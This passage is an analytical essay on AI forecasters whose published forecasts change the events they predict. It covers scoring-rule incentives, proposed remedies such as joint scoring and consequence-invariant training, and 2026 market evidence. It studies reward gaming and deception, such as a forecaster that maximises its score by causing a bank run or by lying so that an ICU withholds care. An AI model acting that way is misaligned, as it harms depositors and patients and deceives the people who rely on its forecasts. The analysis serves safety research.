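A forecaster could therefore steer outcomes with little loss of accuracy even before the slope reaches 1. At a slope of 0.8, it could move an outcome by ten points with an error of 2.5 points, which would take about 1,600 similar forecasts to detect. At a slope of 0.06, it could not move an outcome that far, because even raising a forecast from 50% to 100% would move the outcome by only three points.

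The proponents placed the difference in kind at a slope of 1, where a second self-consistent forecast becomes possible. That threshold matters for a forecaster that is never wrong, but one that can be slightly wrong without anyone noticing already has considerable freedom to choose outcomes at a slope of 0.8. At the slopes researchers have measured, however, the sceptics are right that a forecaster would soon damage its reputation by trying to steer events.

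### When several forecasts would come true

A forecaster can choose between outcomes without making an error if more than one forecast would prove accurate once published. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that resembles Merton's bank, in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the paper's formula, the probability of a run would match the forecast if the AI published 10%, 60% or 90%.

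The way developers train the AI might decide which of these forecasts it publishes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if developers repeatedly retrain it on what happened after its previous forecast, the forecast it settles on depends on accidents such as the starting point. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 59% drifts down to 10%, while one that starts at 61% drifts up to 90%. They consider this safer than letting the AI pursue the best possible score, because the AI is not choosing the outcome for a purpose. But depositors would still lose their savings if the training happened to lead to a bank run.

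The operator could also decide which forecast to publish, for example by telling the AI always to choose the lowest self-consistent figure. An operator who had bet against the bank could have it choose the highest instead. Nobody could detect this by comparing forecasts with results, because both policies would be equally accurate.

Heitzig tries to remove the oracle's choice by making it report a range under a fixed rule. In his founder example, the start-up has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. One version of the rule starts with that figure and keeps adding the chances of success that would result if people acted on any part of the range so far. This gives values from 10% to about 26%, plus some isolated values up to 40%. It never reaches the self-consistent forecasts of 80% and 90%, because 40% is below the tipping point at 80%. A second version includes every self-consistent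 forecast from the start and reports 10% to 90%.

By his formula, the founder's chance of success would be about 22% after she and her investors read the first answer and 41% after they read the second. The oracle has nothing to choose in either version, but whoever picks the version can nearly double her chance. Heitzig accepts that picking the version is a real decision.

### Choosing what to publish

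A forecaster can also affect decisions by choosing how much of its knowledge to reveal. Economists study this kind of choice under the name "Bayesian persuasion".

Suppose 20 of 100 companies will fail this year. A forecaster can identify which ones, but a lender knows only that the failure rate is 20%. The lender refuses credit to any company with at least a 40% chance of failing. If the forecaster publishes nothing, the lender refuses nobody. If it publishes 100% for the 20 failing companies and 0% for the rest, he refuses 20. But the forecaster could instead group the 20 failing companies with 30 sound ones, publish 40% for each of these 50, and publish 0% for the rest. The lender would then refuse 50 companies, although the forecasts would still be calibrated.

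Calibration limits how much the forecaster can influence the lender. If it covers all 100 companies, its forecasts must average 20%, because 20 will fail. The lender already expected that rate, so the forecaster can raise his estimate for some companies only by lowering it for others. It can't make him refuse more than 50, because 20 failures spread over a larger group would give each company less than a 40% chance of failing.

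The limit is weaker when forecasts cause failures. Suppose a third of sound companies would fail if they couldn't borrow. The forecaster could then publish a 47% chance of failure for all 100 companies. The lender would refuse them all, about 27 of the 80 sound companies would fail along with the other 20, and the forecast would be correct. The forecasts must still average out to the share that fails, but publishing them would have raised that share from 20% to 47%.

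The limit also assumes that the lender understands what it means when the forecaster doesn't mention a company. Suppose that, out of 100 companies, the forecaster names only the 20 that will fail. A lender who knows that it always does this will conclude that the other 80 are safe. A lender who doesn't know this will still give each of those 80 a 20% chance of failing, so his average estimate for all 100 rises from 20% to 36%, even though everything the forecaster published was true.

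A forecaster could also influence outcomes by choosing when to publish. If it learns in March that a company will fail, it can publish this before or after the lender decides in April. Both forecasts would be correct, but only the earlier one could stop the loan. An operator can discourage vague forecasts by scoring squared error, since grouping the companies gives an average error of 0.12 and full disclosure gives 0. To keep the forecaster from withholding or delaying forecasts selectively, the operator would also have to fix in advance which questions it must answer and when.

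### Why rewarding accuracy does not ensure neutrality

So far, the forecaster has had room to steer but no particular reason to do so. A reward for accuracy can supply one.

Forecasters' scores usually come from a "proper scoring rule", such as squared error. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster that cannot affect the outcome gets its best expected score only by reporting what it believes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that once forecasts can affect outcomes, a dishonest forecast scores better in some situations under every such rule, even when the slope is below 1 and there is a single self-consistent forecast.

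Part of a forecaster's squared error comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the forecaster can shrink this part by pushing the event's probability towards 0% or 100%. Its total error falls if this reduction is larger than the error added by the inaccuracy of its forecast.

Chan calculates the best-scoring forecast for an event that moves towards whatever the forecaster publishes. If *p* is the self-consistent forecast and *s* is below 0.5, the best-scoring forecast is:

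best-scoring forecast = *p* + *s*(2*p* − 1)/(2 − 4*s*)

The result cannot go below 0% or above 100%. When the slope exceeds 0.5, the best-scoring forecast is always either 0% or 100%. The table shows this for an event with a 60% chance, for which an honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.240.

| Response slope | Best-scoring forecast | Probability that results | Expected squared error |
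|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 60.7% | 60.0% | 0.240 |
| 0.14 | 61.9% | 60.3% | 0.240 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 92% | 0.080 |

At slopes like those measured so far, exaggerating gains the forecaster almost no accuracy and barely changes the event's probability. At a slope of 0.8, exaggerating cuts the forecaster's error by two-thirds and makes the event nearly certain. It would also raise an event with a 51% chance to about 90%, but would lower one with a 49% chance to about 10%. A forecaster with no preference about the event would therefore widen a two-point difference to about 80 points.

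The newspaper's bank shows what can happen when several forecasts are self-consistent. The table gives the results of five possible forecasts, calculated using Oesterheld and colleagues' formula.

| Published chance of a bank run | Chance that results | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

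An honest forecaster scores equally well by forecasting a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run. But the best score comes from announcing that a run is certain, which makes one 94.6% likely. An AI that maximised this score would cause the run even if it had no interest in the bank, and its forecast would be only 5.4 percentage points too high.

Pushing events towards certainty is not always the best strategy. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is low enough for the unit to withhold the extra care, so 90% of these patients die. Its expected squared error is 0.13. Any forecast high enough to trigger the extra care would have an expected squared error of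 at least 0.41, because only 20% of these patients would then die.

A better scoring rule can solve only part of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for questions with two possible answers, some rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one. But such a rule must penalise the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. The rule would still favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast, so the choice of rule could determine whether the bank survives. For questions with three or more possible answers, they prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

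Chan considers adding audits, with a fine for misreporting the probability. For the event with a 60% chance and a slope of 0.4, an expected fine equal to the square of the forecast's distance from 60% would lower the best-scoring forecast from 80% to about 63%. However, the auditor would need some idea of the true probability, and Chan doubts that anyone could impose such a fine on an algorithm.

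### How a forecaster might acquire the motive

Developers may never deliberately reward an AI for changing events, and could train it only on historical questions, whose outcomes it cannot affect. Hudson lists several ways it could still develop a motive to influence events. An AI might learn to search for whichever forecast would score best, and keep doing so on questions whose outcomes it can influence. Competition between companies could also favour forecasters that make events more predictable, even if nobody intended this. Developers might build powerful systems by methods other than the usual step-by-step adjustment to reduce error.

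A result from the boxes game of Naito and Shirado suggests how selection might work. In a study where 201 people played repeatedly, one version of the "AI" always predicted that the player would take both boxes, and the other always predicted one box. Overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted to the predictions. The gain came from the two-box version, while the accuracy of the one-box version stayed about the same. A company that tested both versions and kept the more accurate one would have selected for influence, although neither version used any information about the players.

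### Forecasts that assume nobody will read them

One proposed remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which forecasts as if nobody will read its answer. An operator could, for example, withhold a random tenth of the forecasts and score only those. Readers' reactions to the published forecasts would then not affect the score, so the forecaster would gain nothing by manipulating readers.

Forecasting what would happen if the staff did nothing works well in the intensive care unit. The forecaster would report a 90% risk, the staff would provide extra care, and the risk would fall to 20%. The published figure would not match the result, but the staff would have the information they needed.

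The remedy removes the forecaster's motive to manipulate people, but its forecasts still influence them. Heitzig objects that the remedy works less well when readers want to know what will actually happen. The complacent voters in Chan's model, for example, would read a forecast of 90% when the real chance was 64%.

Withholding valuable forecasts also does harm. In a tenth of cases, someone would have to go without a medical forecast, and the forecaster could learn only from those cases.

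### Making forecasters compete

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action a decision-maker might take. In the hospital, the forecaster would estimate the patient's risk with extra care and, separately, without it. If the forecast affects the patient only through the unit's decision, specifying that decision removes the effect from each answer.

But the forecaster could influence which action the unit chooses. If it honestly reports 20% with care and 90% without, the unit provides care and the expected squared error is 0.16. If it claims that care would raise the risk above 90%, the unit withholds care and the expected error on the honest 90% forecast is only 0.09. Nobody would discover the lie, because the unit would never test what happens with care.

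Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each against the others. With two, each receives its own score minus its rival's. When both are honest, each expects a net score of zero whatever the unit does. Making the result more predictable would raise both forecasters' own scores equally, so neither would gain from it.

The rivals also have a reason to expose each other's lies. Suppose one forecaster claims that the risk with care is 95%, while the other honestly says 20%. If the unit relies on the more hopeful forecast for each action, it will provide care. The first forecaster's expected error is then 0.72 and the honest one's is 0.16, so the liar loses by 0.56. Hudson proves that, among rules that reward honesty once the action is fixed and treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition gives the desired result. In a simple simulation, AI models trained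 this way did not learn to manipulate decisions, and models that had already learned to do so stopped.

The proof assumes that the forecasters have the same information. An earlier version of the paper, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), identifies relaxing this assumption and testing the method in more complex settings as the main remaining work. The assumption matters most for a forecaster that is much better than its rivals. If its only rival always forecast 50%, the rival's squared error would be 0.25 whatever happened. The rival's score would therefore be a constant, and subtracting it from the better forecaster's score would not change that forecaster's original incentive.

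Two copies of the same AI would know the same things, but the method also relies on each forecaster treating the other's answer as fixed. Copies might instead reason that whatever one does, the other will do too.

This kind of competition suits a hospital's forecasts better than public ones, because a hospital has a decision-maker who can list the possible actions. A central bank could also ask how likely a bank is to fail with and without a deposit guarantee. But if it published the answers, depositors would react to them too, so the forecasts could still change the outcome in a way the questions didn't cover. If its assumptions hold, joint scoring removes a forecaster's motive to manipulate the decision-maker, but the decision-maker still relies on the forecasts, as intended.

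### Training that ignores the consequences

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose using training to remove the motive to choose outcomes. Their design, called Scientist AI, learns from a fixed set of records and tries to estimate how likely statements are to be true, given that evidence. In what they call "consequence-invariant" training, developers must not reward or select a version of the AI based on what happens, or what they expect to happen, after it publishes its answers.

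Besides direct rewards, the ban rules out releasing several versions and keeping whichever forecasts most accurately in the real world, because that version might have succeeded by changing events. Developers could still add the results of these forecasts to a later version's training data, but only as ordinary evidence about the world.

The AI could still predict the effects of its own forecasts. It would treat publishing a forecast as an action and estimate what would follow, as it would for any other action. A separate program would then decide what to publish. If several forecasts were self-consistent, it would choose between them using explicit rules that people could inspect. If none were, it could choose the one closest to being self-consistent. It could also withhold a forecast whose publication seemed too likely to cause harm.

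Bengio and colleagues argue that training of this kind is unlikely to produce a dangerous AI by accident. Their upper bound on the probability is the largest share of dangerous AIs among all those with a similar training error, multiplied by how many times more common training could make them. With invented figures, if one in a million were dangerous and training could make them at most 100 times more common, the probability would be no more than one in 10,000. They argue that both quantities should be small but have not measured them in a working system.

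Their argument concerns harms that an AI could cause only through large errors or many coordinated ones. Choosing between 10% and 90% for the newspaper's bank requires no error. In this design, the program that publishes the forecasts makes that choice, following rules that people write. The AI would have no motive to prefer a bank run, but its operator might, and the safety argument excludes deliberate misuse. It also leaves open what happens when several such AIs interact.

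Inspectors could at least find an operator's rule more easily than a preference hidden inside an AI. A rule to publish the least harmful self-consistent forecast would favour 10% for the bank. Most people would accept that purpose, but the rule would still steer events. The rule would be harder to apply to elections, because people disagree about which result is less harmful.

Withholding the forecast would not always avoid the problem. If the AI normally publishes a figure for every bank and one day omits one bank, depositors may assume the missing figure was alarming and start withdrawing their money.

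## Early signs that would favour one side or the other

To measure a forecaster's influence, researchers would need to compare what happens when people see a forecast with what happens when they don't. When several forecasts would each come true if issued, the forecaster's record can't show how much influence it had or that anyone chose between them.

### Why a good record is not enough

Suppose an AI system picks 100 financially sound companies at random and announces that each has a 60% chance of failing within a year. Without the forecasts, five would fail. But lenders believe the forecasts and refuse the companies new loans, so 60 fail. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, although the AI knew nothing about the companies. An AI that had found 100 troubled companies and correctly judged their chances would have the same record.

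When a forecast is wrong, people normally see that it doesn't match events and look for the mistake. Because lenders acted on the AI's forecasts, nobody had a reason to look. If lenders had ignored the forecasts, 95 companies would have survived and the AI would have lost its reputation. A self-negating forecast does look wrong, sometimes undeservedly, as when the 2014 Ebola forecast helped to prevent the epidemic it projected.

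The hidden mistake can also grow. Lenders who see 60 failures will give the next forecast more weight. If developers add the failures to the training data, the next version of the AI will learn that companies like these are fragile.

Sometimes a forecast changes only the measurement. If police send extra officers to a district with a high crime forecast, they may record more offences even though residents commit no more than before. Researchers therefore need a measure of the outcome that doesn't depend on people who have seen the forecast.

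### Publishing forecasts at random

The most direct test is to publish forecasts for a random subset of comparable questions. Suppose an AI gives each of 1,000 small companies a 30% chance of failing. Researchers publish the forecasts for a random 500 and keep the rest secret. If 150 companies fail in the secret group and 180 in the published group, the estimated effect of publication is a six-point rise in the failure rate. That is about two standard errors, so it is only just distinguishable from luck.

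This estimates the effect of publishing a forecast instead of publishing none. To estimate the response slope, researchers would have to vary the published figure, for example by publishing 28% for half the companies and 32% for the other half. A slope of 0.8 would produce a 3.2-point difference in the failure rate, which would take about 3,300 companies to detect. Detecting a slope of 0.14 would take about 107,000.

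Publishing 20% and 40% would cut the second number to about 4,300, but each figure would be ten points wrong, and some companies might lose loans as a result. The researchers could warn lenders about the deliberate errors, but lenders might then give the figures less weight.

The design also fails if the two groups affect each other. A lender who turns down a company in the published group may lend the money to a competitor in the secret group. The competitor then becomes less likely to fail, and the comparison exaggerates the effect of publication.

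Random publication would be unethical for bank failures, because a published warning could start a run. Withholding a forecast that could save a patient's life would also be wrong. Where a forecaster can't reach everyone at once, researchers could publish forecasts in randomly chosen areas first and in the others later, so everyone would still receive them.

A forecaster could publish its financial market forecasts at randomly chosen minutes. Other news would then be as likely to arrive just before a forecast as just after it, so if prices consistently jumped just after publication across many forecasts, publication would be the cause.

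### Comparing sealed and published forecasts

In the second design, the forecaster gives all its forecasts to an independent body before anyone knows which ones will become public. The body keeps some sealed until the events are over. Accuracy on the sealed questions shows how well the forecaster predicts when it can't influence anyone. The gap between its accuracy on the sealed and published questions shows how much influence helped or harmed its record. In the example of the 100 sound companies, about 5% of those with sealed forecasts would fail, which would expose the AI's ignorance.

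A capable forecaster would need to give two figures for each question, because publishing a forecast may change the right answer. For Chan's candidate with the complacent supporters, it would give 90% if the forecast stayed sealed and about 78% if it became public. The 12-point difference is the forecaster's estimate of its influence, and results from the sealed and published groups would show whether such estimates are right.

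The independent body has to choose at random which forecasts to seal. If the forecaster chose, it could publish its forecasts on easy questions and seal those on hard ones, and its published record would look better for that reason alone.

National elections are poorly suited to either design. Each produces only one result. Voters would also still see other forecasts if one were sealed, so researchers could measure only the effect of adding one more. Hundreds of local elections with no other forecasts would work better.

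Researchers can learn from accidents where experiments are impossible. On election night in 2018, bond yields moved in response to a mistaken FiveThirtyEight forecast, which was caused by a model error rather than news. Researchers could study faults and outages in a widely used AI forecaster in a similar way.

### Prediction-market odds in the news

The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns reach, and it comes from prediction markets rather than from AI forecasters alone. Trading reached a record $123.6 billion in October, up 58% from September and more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), an AI-generated news article that cites the investment firm a16z crypto. The October total is consistent with ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026), which reports $19.46 billion in trading for one week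 in September and attributes 80.5% of it to Kalshi.

Little of this money is bet on events that a forecast might steer. In the 30 days to 20 November, sports bets and parlays (combinations of several bets) made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume, while finance and economics made up less than 1%, according to a Fortune report summarised in UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%*. *Kalshi, Polymarket piled on media deals ahead of the midterms* (2026) reports that election contracts had attracted about $1.5 billion across Kalshi and its rival Polymarket before the US midterm elections in November.

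News organisations have given the odds a much larger audience. CNN and CNBC signed deals with Kalshi in December 2025. In *How Kalshi infects the news*, Rupar and Legum (2026) counted 58 CNBC articles published by July that did little more than report that a Kalshi market existed. One reported that traders expected Spencer Pratt to reach the Los Angeles mayoral run-off, but he did not. CBS presents Kalshi's odds alongside its own polls, according to Truthout's *CBS Touts Using Data From Kalshi, Their Sponsor, in Election Coverage*. The Wall Street Journal's homepage features a Polymarket forecast.

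CNN planned to keep prediction-market odds off the air on election night, and Fox's agreement with Kalshi excludes political coverage.

There is some evidence that viewers believe the odds. *Kalshi, Polymarket piled on media deals ahead of the midterms* describes a study by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, in which voters were more likely to expect a candidate to win if markets gave that candidate at least a 67% chance. Odds of 33% made them doubt that the candidate could win. But Gerber and colleagues found that people could change their beliefs about an election without changing whether they voted. Markets also gave Flávio Bolsonaro high odds of winning Brazil's 2026 presidential election, which he lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

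AI systems already bet on these markets, so their forecasts affect the odds shown on television even when no broadcaster mentions AI. An AI forecaster could reach a very large audience this way, but its forecast would be only one of many influences on the price.

### Firms that trade on AI forecasts

Besides the founder who reported turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi, Alexander met another who said his firm was beating the stock market by 25%. The firm used a market-neutral portfolio, which is meant to make money whether or not the market rises. Alexander believes this second claim but concedes in Astral Codex Ten that the result could be luck.

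Trading by institutions on Kalshi rose from $622.7 million in April to $26.3 billion in October, and active institutional accounts from 312 to 822. Public data don't show what these institutions traded, and UA.News gives no figure for how many relied on AI. The economist Karl Whelan suggests that much of the growth may come from funds and bookmakers offering sports parlays to retail customers.

A Kalshi contract held to the end pays according to what happened, so consistent profits suggest that the forecasts were accurate. Stock-market profits, however, could come from accuracy or from influence, since a share price can rise just because other investors copy the forecaster. A fund that published its forecasts after buying could profit from influence alone.

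### The Citrini scenario

The best-documented market reaction of 2026 followed a scenario about AI rather than a forecast by an AI. On Sunday 22 February, the small research firm Citrini published an essay written as a memo from June 2028, in which AI had replaced so many office workers that US unemployment had reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index had fallen 38%. The preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and credits two human sources, Citrini and the investor Alap Shah.

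On Monday the S&P 500 fell by about 1%, and a large software fund fell by more than 4%. Shares in companies the essay named, including DoorDash and American Express, also fell, according to NDTV Profit's *Citrini Founder Shocked His AI Prediction Spurred Stocks Selloff*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

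It is unclear how large a part the essay played. Investors were also worried about new US tariffs, and on the same day the AI company Anthropic released a tool for working with COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* reports that IBM, which sells systems that run COBOL, fell 13.2%, its worst day since 2000. The falls in the companies Citrini named suggest more strongly that the essay had an effect, but it probably named companies already exposed to fears about AI.

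The index rose 0.8% on Tuesday, recovering most of Monday's loss, according to *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street* (Rennison, 2026). Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, rejected the idea that AI would rapidly raise unemployment. The trading firm Citadel Securities soon published a rebuttal, in which it pointed out that advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. The firm also argued that limited computing power and slow adoption would prevent such a collapse, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

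Sceptics can point to the quick recovery and the public disagreement. Proponents can reply that an essay with no claim to accuracy may have helped move the market, so a trusted AI might move it further. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, thought the essay had given already anxious investors something to focus on. His explanation resembles Arifovic and Jiang's laboratory result, in which announcements had a strong effect only when players were very unsure what others would do.

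A one-day fall in share prices is also no evidence that the essay's scenario was fulfilling itself. For that to happen, fear would have to lead companies to cut jobs and consumers to cut spending. Van Geelen said he published the essay to help prevent a crisis like the one it described.

### Measuring reliance on similar models

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which sets out a conceptual model without fitting it to data, suggests measuring what firms do by averaging the correlation between traders' actions across all pairs. Counting the firms that use the same AI model would not show how much influence it has, because some may ignore its advice. The paper separates an AI agent's recommendation from the action that follows, because a firm's approval rules can block or delay a trade.

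A high correlation could still mean that everyone had reacted to the same news. Researchers could test this by comparing pairs of similar firms. If the correlation were 0.5 for pairs of lenders that share a model and 0.3 for pairs that don't, the shared model might explain the difference. A model update would be a stronger test. If all the lenders using the model changed their decisions on the day of the update and the others did not, news would be an unlikely explanation.

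Van Geelen saw a small example of reliance on AI when an investor told him that the Citrini scenario was wrong. He asked why, and the investor's explanation came from Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

### What to watch

The table lists eight indicators. The expectations are inferred from each side's argument, and the readings are the latest found.

| What to measure | What sceptics would expect | What proponents would expect | Latest reading |
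|---|---|---|---|
| Response slope as a forecaster's record improves | Little change | A steady rise, passing 1 for outcomes like bank runs | No reading for an AI forecaster; about 0.14 in the 2014 poll experiment |
| Price moves after an AI forecast is published | Small, and soon reversed | Lasting, and larger for forecasters with better records | No clear case found; a 1% fall after the human-written Citrini scenario, mostly reversed the next day (February 2026) |
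| Share of decisions that rely on one model or similar models | Low, or limited by human approval | High, with firms acting together | No measurement found |
| Agreement among rival AI forecasters | Frequent disagreement | Close agreement, including shared errors | Two systems gave similar answers to two unresolved questions (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) |
| Rules or contracts tied to forecasts | Rare, with room for human judgement | Common and automatic | No clear example found |
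| People acting to defy a forecast | Common | Rare, or too weak to change the outcome | Alexander kept supporting a treaty that AI systems gave little chance (July 2026) |
| Accuracy of the best AI forecasters | A plateau near the best humans | Continued gains well beyond them | Statistically level with superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) |
| Use of forecasts by newsrooms | One source among several | One figure that replaces the others | Odds shown alongside polls on CBS; kept off CNN on election night (autumn 2026) |

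The first indicator matters most because it measures influence directly, while the others measure conditions for influence or possible signs of it. For example, a plateau in accuracy would make a near-infallible forecaster less likely, but a good forecaster could still gain influence if more people saw its forecasts or let software act on them.

Contracts tied to forecasts are easy to confuse with contracts tied to events. UA.News describes a recycling company that used Kalshi to protect itself against changes in cardboard prices. Its contract depended on an official price index, so a forecast could not trigger a payment. If a loan agreement instead raised the interest rate whenever an AI put the borrower's chance of default above 20%, the higher rate could itself cause the default. Regulators could look for such clauses in loan and insurance contracts long before anyone could measure a response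 slope.

Defiance also needs careful interpretation, because people may defy a forecast they believe as well as one they doubt. Alexander doubted the forecast, so his support for the treaty is a sign that it carried little weight with him. If a party's supporters believed a forecast of defeat and campaigned harder because of it, they would be defying a forecast that had strongly influenced them.

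### When bettors try to bring about an outcome

People who have bet on an event can also try to cause it, as in the parable of the Predict-O-Matic. Randomly hiding forecasts would not reveal this effect, because the motive comes from the bet and would exist even if nobody else saw the odds. Researchers could instead compare similar events with high and low betting limits.

The market can still look accurate, because the bettor's purchases raise the price before the event happens.

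The evidence so far is thin and covers several kinds of misconduct. Astral Codex Ten mentions rare cases of bettors who threatened journalists into covering up information that would have made them lose their bets. These bettors were trying to change what the public learned, which can decide a bet without changing the event. In late October, Polymarket was investigating suspicious trades around the Israeli elections. Such trades may come from people with inside information, who profit from an outcome without causing it.

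More accurate forecasts could make this problem worse. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a contract that pays $1 if it does costs 10 cents. Someone who spends $10,000 on contracts and then causes the event makes a profit of $90,000. If AI traders discover that the event would almost never happen by itself and push the price down to 2 cents, the same $10,000 would make a profit of $490,000, if enough contracts were for sale at that price. Traders who suspected interference would keep the price higher, and a limit on the size of bets would reduce the reward.
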